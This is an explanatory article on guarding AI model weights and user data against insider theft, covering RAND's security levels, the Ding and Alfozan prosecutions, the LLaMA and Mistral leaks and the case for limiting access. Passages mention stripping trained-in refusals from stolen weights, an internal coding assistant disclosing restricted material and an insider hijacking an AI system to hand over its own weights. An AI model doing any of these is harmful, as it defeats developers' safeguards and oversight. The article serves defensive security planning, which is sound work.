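# Protecting AI model weights and user data from insider theft: multifactor authentication and limits on developer access

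## Model weights, user data and the people who can reach them

Companies that develop AI models hold model weights and user data, both of which a person could copy and take. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that encode what it can do. User data are the conversations, uploaded files, stored memories and account credentials that an AI service holds for its users. Both attract outside hackers, but an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises, does not have to break in. Multifactor authentication, which requires at least two different kinds of proof from anyone who logs in, makes it harder for a stranger to pass as an employee. Access limits determine how many employees can reach an asset and what they can do with it.

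### What the weights are

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The architecture is the plan of that calculation, and the weights are the values that fill it in. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them over enormous amounts of text until the predictions are good.

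Nearly all the money spent on building a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND and the source of much of the vocabulary used here, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need that kind of money, the training data and the engineering skill to reproduce the weights, but a thief can copy the file without any of these.

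The copy does exactly what the original does, because the same numbers in the same plan give the same model. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing for anyone to notice, and the developer has no way to take a copy back. What the copy lacks is supervision. A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but those safeguards surround the model and do not travel with the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of stolen weights to those of models whose developers publish the weights openly, except that the thief's version might come with no mitigations at all. (Where a developer has already published a model's weights, there is no longer any point in guarding its own copies.)

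The largest models take up terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but it is a conspicuous amount of data to send out over a company network, and RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. However, engineers can round each weight to four bits and still get decent performance, which would shrink this model to half a terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take the smaller version.

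According to RAND, a thief needs only the architecture and enough computing power for inference (running the finished model) to use the file. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. But a file of terabytes is too large for a laptop and needs a group of AI processors with enough combined memory to hold it. Governments and large companies own such machines and others can rent them, but an employee acting alone might well prefer to hand the file to somebody who already has them.

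*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of techniques, points out that a stolen weight file gives its holder a working capability at once, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But a method can leak in a short conversation or leave with an engineer who remembers it, while nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Controls on copying therefore offer some protection for weights that they do not offer for ideas.

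### What user data include

A typical chatbot service stores its users' conversations, the documents and images they upload, and their account details. People ask these services about their health, debts and employers, so a conversation log can be as sensitive as a medical file.

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email program, holds more user data than a chatbot. If it has a memory feature, it keeps notes about the user between sessions, so facts the user mentioned months apart are stored together. If the user connects other accounts, it can also read a mailbox, a calendar or a company's shared files. It usually does this with an access token, a string of characters that the email provider or other service accepts instead of the user's password. Anyone who copies a mailbox's token may be able to open the mailbox too, until the token expires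 or the user revokes it. A theft at the AI company can therefore spread to services the company does not run and expose people who wrote to the user but never had an account with the AI service.

Years of one person's conversations may take up only a few megabytes, about as much as a handful of photographs, and a thief targeting that person needs to take nothing else. A cap on outgoing data that would stretch the theft of a terabyte of weights over months would let those conversations through in seconds. RAND's report covers only the theft of weights, so a company's standing on RAND's scale, described below, is little evidence of how well it protects user data.

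### Who handles them on an ordinary day

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, each with different people working in it: training, research on trained models, use by the developer's own staff, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model on its own premises.

During training, engineers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of computation if hardware fails. Researchers fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Evaluators test what it can do and how it fails. Another team loads it onto the machines that answer the public's requests, and an on-call engineer investigates when answers become slow or strange. Several of these jobs give people a reason to make another copy of the weights. RAND notes that researchers may put the weights on a separate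 server to work with them, and that an organisation may have several untracked copies.

Some of the people with access work for other firms. A developer that rents its computing power relies on the cloud provider's staff to maintain the machines. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it distributed its unreleased weights to nobody outside the company except Microsoft, its technology partner. OpenAI therefore had to trust Microsoft's employees as well as its own. Cleaners and maintenance workers also have physical access, since they can enter rooms that hold sensitive machines. RAND describes a case at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, where attackers posing as night cleaners fitted devices that recorded what staff typed.

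Other employees and contractors handle user data. A support agent may open an account to see why a customer cannot log in. A reviewer may read a conversation that an automatic filter has flagged, and a contractor may grade a sample of answers to improve the next model. Engineers who maintain the databases can often read what is in them. Encryption on disk offers limited protection against these people, because the service has to decrypt a conversation before the model can process it, and somebody administers the software that decrypts it.

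Programs have access too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an internal coding assistant that has wide access to a company's code and may show an employee material they don't have permission to see.

### Four kinds of insider, and one outsider who looks like them

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on sabotaged AI models, notes that an insider starts with valid credentials and knowledge of the systems, whereas an external attacker must first get past the company's perimeter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a company's in-house models are both worth stealing and powerful tools that can multiply the damage a malicious insider does with them.

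Insiders differ a good deal in how they come to do harm.

- A malicious employee acts on their own account. The motive may be money, a grievance, a job offer from a competitor, or a conviction that the company's work ought to be public.
- A bribed or coerced employee acts for someone else, sometimes without knowing for whom. RAND stresses that a recruiter need not reveal who they are or what they want, and can shape the story to the target's own beliefs: an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may hear from a supposed ally who wants to slow it down. The payment may look like a fee for trying out a new product. Or the recruiter asks for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threatens to report the employee unless more follow.
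- An impostor joins the company under a false identity, or with an allegiance that the employer knows nothing about. RAND calls the more elaborate form candidate placement, in which a state trains people years ahead to be attractive applicants. Because many organisations hire on similar criteria, one trained agent can suit several of them.
- A careless employee means no harm. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits. Its account of the breach at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, begins with a media program on an employee's personal computer; the flaw that the attackers used had been fixable for more than two years.

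These categories overlap, and people move between them, but the distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Training helps careless employees but doesn't stop thieves. A background check at hiring offers little protection if an honest engineer's family is threatened three years later, and impostors prepare specifically to pass it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with more than 20 specialists and leaders, lists vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the problems that call for coordination between companies and government.

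A computer system may be unable to distinguish an outsider using a stolen login from an insider. When attackers took tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, they used a valid credential stolen from a subcontractor. A better identity check can stop this kind of theft, but not theft by the real subcontractor.

### Authentication, authorisation and audit

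Security engineers divide access control into three jobs, which a hotel can illustrate. Authentication is checking that someone is who they claim to be, as when a desk clerk compares a guest's face with their passport photograph. Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated person or program may do, as when the clerk issues a key card that opens one room and the gym until Friday noon. Audit is keeping a record of access that can be reviewed, such as the locks' list of which card opened which door and when, which the manager can check.

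Suppose a watch disappears from a hotel room. If a stranger picked up a cleaner's card in the corridor and used it, authentication failed, because the lock checked only the card, not who was holding it. A lock that also required a fingerprint would have kept the stranger out. If the cleaner took the watch, every check worked as designed, because she was who she claimed to be and had permission to enter the room. The record of door openings may help to catch her the next day, but only a narrower permission or a colleague in the room would have made the theft difficult.

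Permission to use material does not include permission to take it away. Under the definitions used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insider who passes material to an unauthorised party acts without authorisation, even if the insider's own access is valid. This limit is hard to enforce because computers can control who opens a file far more easily than what that person does with it afterwards.

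### RAND's attackers and security levels

Specialists need to agree on whom they are defending against before they can compare defences. RAND's 2024 report proposed terms for describing these attackers, which AI companies and policy researchers have used since. For the report, RAND read widely in the security literature and interviewed 32 people, according to the methods chapter (31 in the conclusion): six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

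From this they compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could advance towards the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as copying a model's behaviour by questioning it at length
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
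- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placed candidates

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely to be used, or if several experts vouched for uses that were not public. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of a given size was to succeed using each vector against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND sorts those operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

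| Attacker category | Approximate scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
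| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has all the measures of SL1 and SL2. Each level corresponds to a category of attacker, and a measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack vector it blocks.

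The threat model first includes insiders at SL3. RAND states that SL2 leaves them out, even though it calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". Meeting the SL2 benchmark therefore gives a developer no grounds to claim that it could stop a thief on its own staff. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates for convenience, because a robust defence costs about the same against either. The two have little else in common, since a syndicate may have a million dollars but no access, while a researcher has a login but no budget. The measures against them overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. Each OC3 score describes whichever member of the category is best at the attack in question, so a reader cannot tell from it what an insider alone could do.

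All of this is expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody could have calculated the odds from past cases. RAND describes its ratings as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but their ratings of the human-intelligence vectors varied widely. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, also has a commercial interest in the subject. He co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing and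 audits to AI developers, as Gekker and colleagues disclose in a paper he also co-wrote.

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and expand the appendix on attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their 2026 follow-up as an extension of the framework. They reprint the attacker categories and the five levels unchanged, except that they rename the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for techniques. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was not yet attainable. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published the first revision of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

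## What insiders have taken from AI companies

No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, but insiders have taken other material from AI companies. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have won a conviction against an engineer who copied documents from Google and have charged another with bugging a meeting room at OpenAI, and neither case depends on a stolen login.

### Linwei Ding at Google

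Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, software and models, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the US Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of his indictment. The indictment alleges that he began copying some of this information to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022.

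According to the indictment published by the US Department of Justice, he copied data from Google's files into Apple Notes, a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network. Google had data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving a network, and the indictment says it monitored and logged certain transfers. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the software raised no alarm. Such software often recognises a protected file by its label, its format or a match with a known original, and a PDF made from a note may no longer have any of these. The uploads may also have been harder to notice because they went to a Google service, and a Google laptop sends data to Google's services all day.

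According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors' count of the files Ding took from Google rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the revised one of February 2025. At trial they presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives 14,000 pages, 105 of them containing trade secrets; that may be a count of everything he uploaded. The first indictment gives 2 May 2023 as the end of the uploads, while the department's summary of the trial evidence dates them from approximately May 2022 to April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

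The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer, including Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom network card. They contained no model weights, and a company would have needed engineers, hardware and a great deal of money to use the files. Ding was trying to assemble all of these. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

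Google noticed the uploads very late. According to the indictment, it detected a new batch in early December 2023. Ding then told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier network activity and found the previous year's uploads only at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Ding had also lent his access badge to a colleague, who scanned it at a Google building that December so that Ding would seem to be at work while he was in China. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft*, 2024).

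A stricter login would not have stopped Ding, because he was who he claimed to be and had permission to read the material. Data loss prevention failed once he changed the form of what he was copying. The network records contained evidence of the uploads, but apparently nobody connected it to a theft until the Beijing presentation came to light. Infobae reports that his lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury rejected that defence, but if the claim is true, many other people could have made the same copies.

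A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The jury had heard that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but he did so later, towards the end of 2023.

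Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and the defence asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months minus one day, which was above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding also faces two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). At the sentencing Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*), but in his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The August description ought to worry a security team more, because it would mean a disorganised thief kept going for about a year.

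Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer with permanent residence in the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors' account of his conduct remains an allegation.

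On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The team found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the *Financial Times*. OpenAI said it had used its own AI to trace the device and identify who planted it.

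The criminal complaint states that Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or take part in meetings there, and that security cameras recorded him near it many times before the discovery. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* also reports that he asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and the locations of executives. Antena 3 identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex and reports that he repeatedly asked it about the company's dealings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that such tools might reveal too much. Prosecutors have described Alfozan's questions, but it is less clear whether the answers contained anything he was not entitled to know.

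In a 23 November filing, prosecutors said that a detained former OpenAI engineer had hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). They said he had AI-generated transcripts of some and appeared to have uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

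Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings. According to the complaint, however, the recorder behind the television was installed on about 28 September, two days before it was discovered. If both statements are right, most of the recordings must have come from an earlier installation or from other equipment. Investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026).

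OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" at that time of Alfozan inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code or customer data. Some press reports went further and said he took none. Prosecutors later described audio recordings of meetings, many of which they say contain discussions of what may be trade secrets. The recordings would not contradict OpenAI's statement, because they are a different kind of material from those it listed.

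If the allegations are true, OpenAI had a rule barring Alfozan from the room but either had no lock to enforce it or had one he could get past. A hidden recorder also avoids the controls on a company's files, because it records speech directly onto a memory card. Data loss prevention tools can't inspect the recording unless someone moves it over the company's network, and a person can carry the card home instead. A physical search had a better chance of finding the device, and did find it.

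The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that he is not charged with economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. His lawyers deny that he had any special or covert ties to that government and, according to Antena 3, say he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

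A judge at first kept Alfozan in custody. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relayed CNBC's reporting. On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release and were due to argue the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

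### Engineers who leave for a competitor

Companies take some disputes over departing staff to civil court. A complaint gives one side's account, and if the parties settle, a judge may never decide whether it is true.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot from his work laptop to personal storage around the time he sold some $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order was a precaution while the case went on and did not establish that he had done what xAI claimed. OpenAI has made a similar accusation of its own: a headline in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly has it alleging that an employee who left for Apple took files about an unreleased device.

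Watching employees closely once they give notice would have been too late with Ding, who uploaded the files over about a year and moved them to his own computer before he resigned. Courts are also a limited remedy, because a judge can order an engineer to return or delete files but cannot erase what the engineer remembers of them. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce ordinary non-compete agreements, so an engineer there can usually join a rival immediately. The former employer then has to show that the engineer took particular secrets and not just general skill, which are hard to separate in someone who has spent three years learning to train models.

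### LLaMA and Mistral

Model weights have got out of two companies' control, but in circumstances that hardly fit the word "theft".

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the weights. Meta did not publicly identify the source. An approved recipient most likely passed them on, in which case Meta had deliberately given the leaker a copy.

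In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had given that customer the file. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but not recover the copy.

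If these accounts are right, both leakers acted without authorisation because they broke the conditions on which they held the weights, but neither had to defeat a login or copy a file they were not supposed to have. Once an outside organisation has the weights on its own machines, the developer's access controls no longer apply to that copy, so the developer depends on the recipient's controls and honesty. Meta and Mistral could have kept closer control only by sharing the files with fewer people or by letting outsiders use the models without receiving the weights.

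These models were also small by current standards. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Mistral model had 70 billion, and the leaked files contained rounded versions of them. At four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. RAND's hope that the size of frontier models would make a theft easy to notice does not apply to models like these.

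The *International AI Safety Report 2026* can therefore be right that no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, even though two sets of weights had leaked by then. The prosecutions of 2026 do not change this, because Ding took documents and the charge against Alfozan concerns conversations. No developer appears to have announced a theft of weights since December 2025.

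### Why know-how gets out more easily

The known cases mostly involve documents and talk, partly because these are much easier to take than model weights. Two thousand pages of text can fit into a few dozen megabytes. A transcript of 160 hours of speech, at 150 words a minute, would be about 1.4 million words, or less than ten megabytes. The two-terabyte weight file of a trillion-weight model is some 200,000 times larger than the transcript, so a cap on outgoing data does little to protect either the transcript or one user's conversations. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights gives techniques a separate security scale, and the difference in size alone would be a good reason to do so.

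Know-how also stays useful when its form changes. Ding's files were as useful in PDF as in Google's own formats, and he could have photographed the pages or summarised them in his own words. A thief can't summarise model weights this way, because they are numbers and can run to a trillion.

Secrecy about methods also hinders the work. An engineer can use a model without seeing its weights, but a team trying to improve a training method has to discuss it, write it down and argue about the results. A developer can divide a project so that each group knows only part of it, but the groups then repeat one another's mistakes and have trouble finding faults that involve more than one part. A thief needs resources to apply a stolen method, which offers some protection, but not much against a well-funded competitor or a government.

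### Thefts that nobody detects or reports

Both criminal cases were discovered because someone did something conspicuous. Ding pitched his company at a public investor event while he still worked at Google, and in the other case someone left a recorder plugged into a television. An engineer who copied the same documents and told nobody might never have been investigated.

A company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet, because an announcement can alarm customers and investors and tell the thief what the company knows. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI told its employees but did not announce the breach or report it to the FBI, because it believed the intruder had no ties to a foreign government and had taken no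 information about customers or partners. The intruder was an outsider, but a company could make the same decision about an employee, and might be more inclined to if the employee agreed to leave and return the files.

The absence of confirmed weight thefts could reflect good security, a lack of serious attempts, or a successful theft that nobody noticed. It is somewhat stronger evidence than it would be for documents, because terabytes of outgoing data are harder to miss than a PDF, but it is still weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A thief who published stolen weights would reveal the theft, but a government or company that wanted the capability for itself would run the model in private, where the developer could not see it.

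## The argument for giving fewer people access

A developer that might never find out about a theft has to make copying difficult beforehand, and one way is to reduce the number of people who can do it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, and the copy runs without the developer's safeguards.
2. Every person with access adds a chance of theft, either by that person or by someone who hijacks their account.
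3. Most work does not need the full weights in readable form.
4. Access that no task needs therefore adds risk without benefit.

The fourth is really a conclusion from the other three, so the argument is only as good as they are.

### A stolen copy is permanent

This premise has the best support, because the developer's filters and account bans do not apply to a copied file. Those protections now matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers also train some safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the file can weaken these with further training.

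A leak also makes the developer's service easier to attack. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), leaked weights make it easier to extract confidential information from a model's training data and to find inputs that cause the model to misbehave. An attacker can search for these inputs privately on the stolen copy, then use them against the public version.

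### Each person with access adds some risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the work of many teams gives many people access to a model's weights. An outsider could take over any of their accounts. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They reached some of OpenAI's internal systems and told the company what they had found. Giving fewer people access helps against intruders as well as insider theft, because someone who hijacks an account can reach only what its owner could.

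The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. If each of n people has a probability p of stealing them in a given year, and they decide independently, the probability that nobody steals them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p.

| Yearly chance that one person steals (p) | 1,000 people | 100 people | 50 people | 20 people |
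|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 63% | 39% | 18% |

In the middle row, each person has only a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in any year, yet with 1,000 people a theft is more likely than not. The risk also accumulates over time. With 50 people and the same p, the chance of a theft is 4.9% in one year but 22% over five years.

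The benefit of cutting the access list depends on its starting size. When n times p is well below one, the chance of a theft is roughly n times p, so halving the list roughly halves the risk. When n times p is large, moderate cuts barely reduce the risk. If p is 1%, going from 1,000 people to 500 still leaves the chance of a theft above 99%, and the developer has to cut the list to a few dozen people before the risk falls much.

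### What the calculation leaves out

The lack of confirmed thefts puts only a loose limit on p. If 1,000 people had held access for three years (another illustrative figure) and p were 0.1%, there would be about a 5% chance of no theft in that time. Having no confirmed thefts would be evidence that p is lower, but only if the developer could be sure of noticing a theft.

Most employees would also probably never steal anything, so a few may account for nearly all the risk, and removing everyone else's access doesn't reduce the risk from those few. If one of 1,000 employees is a spy and the developer picks 50 at random to keep access, the spy has a 1 in 20 chance of keeping it. But developers choose by job, and a spy who trained for one of those jobs is more likely than the average employee to keep access.

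The risks from different people are also not independent. A company decision that angers the staff could tempt several of them to steal in the same month, and a flaw in the login system could expose every account at once. A count of people also leaves out programs with access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious insider could hijack a well-behaved AI system and have it hand over its own weights.

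The most serious problem is that spies choose their targets. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's security training in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI has also warned staff about offers of money, eavesdropping in cafes and attempts at seduction. If an intelligence service can approach ten people a year and each approach has a 2% chance of success, its chance of recruiting someone is about 18%, whether the access list has 1,000 names or 20. Shortening the list would constrain the spies only if it left fewer than ten names, and even then they could approach the same person twice.

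Those who keep access also become more attractive targets, because each can reach something that few others can. The developer can respond by protecting them better, which is more affordable when there are fewer of them. RAND calls for extensive screening every six months of employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, which means 2,000 checks a year for 1,000 people but only 100 for 50. If the extra protection halved the success rate of each approach, the 18% would fall to just under 10%.

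Better protection may still not be enough. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a state intelligence service. The calculation is more useful for opportunists, such as an employee with a grievance or an engineer leaving for a competitor. This is because nobody selects them and each additional person with access might become one.

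### Most work does not need a readable copy

RAND states that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. The system that answers the public has to run the model, but people who work on the product or test whether the model gives dangerous advice need only send it text and read its replies. Researchers can even do some further training through software that never shows them the weights.

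But RAND bases this premise on judgement rather than a count of tasks, and it lists exceptions. Many existing workflows give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers. Taking readable weights away from these researchers before they have another way to work would slow them down, and some of their work is meant to make models safer. The premise is probably true of most people on a typical access list, but less clearly so of those whose research depends most on the weights.

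"Without benefit" in the fourth premise is also slightly too strong. An engineer who has not opened the weights for a year may need them urgently when a system fails, and standing access saves the time it would take to ask. But a developer can get most of that benefit by granting access when the need arises, so the argument justifies removing access that people do not use. Where somebody does need the weights, the developer still has to weigh the risk of giving them access against the value of their work.

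### The experts' dispute over numbers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer aggressively reduces the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not say how many experts took each side.

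Much of this disagreement could come from different guesses about p. Someone who puts it at one in a million would estimate that 1,000 people pose a 0.1% risk in a year and would see little reason to disrupt their work. Someone who puts it at 1% would find even 100 people far too many. A third person might accept that 1,000 people are a serious risk but think that twenty cannot train and maintain a frontier model.

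Competition makes companies less likely to sharply reduce the number of people with access, whatever the right number is. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense race "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. Even if he is right about what executives will accept, that doesn't make it any safer to give many people access.

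RAND's own benchmark falls between the two camps. At SL2, which leaves insiders out, the whole relevant development team can have access. At SL3, which covers them, RAND sets three caps:

- 100 people may run code of their own choosing on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may enter an isolated network where they can work with the weights directly.
- 20 people may make copies.

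Like the rest of the benchmark, these caps are expert judgement, so a developer with 60 people in the isolated network has not crossed a known threshold of danger. The caps do show that headcount alone is too crude a measure, since a hundred people who can extract only a little data at a time may well be a smaller risk than twenty who can copy the whole file. RAND suggests that interfaces of this kind can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, because they let more people use the weights without being able to take them.

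### Models that soon lose their value

One objection to restricting access is that many models do not stay valuable long enough to justify it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as still behind the American frontier in July 2026 but good enough to suggest that China might be catching up. Chinese developers also tend to publish their weights. If anyone can soon download an equally capable model, stealing one gives the thief only a head start.

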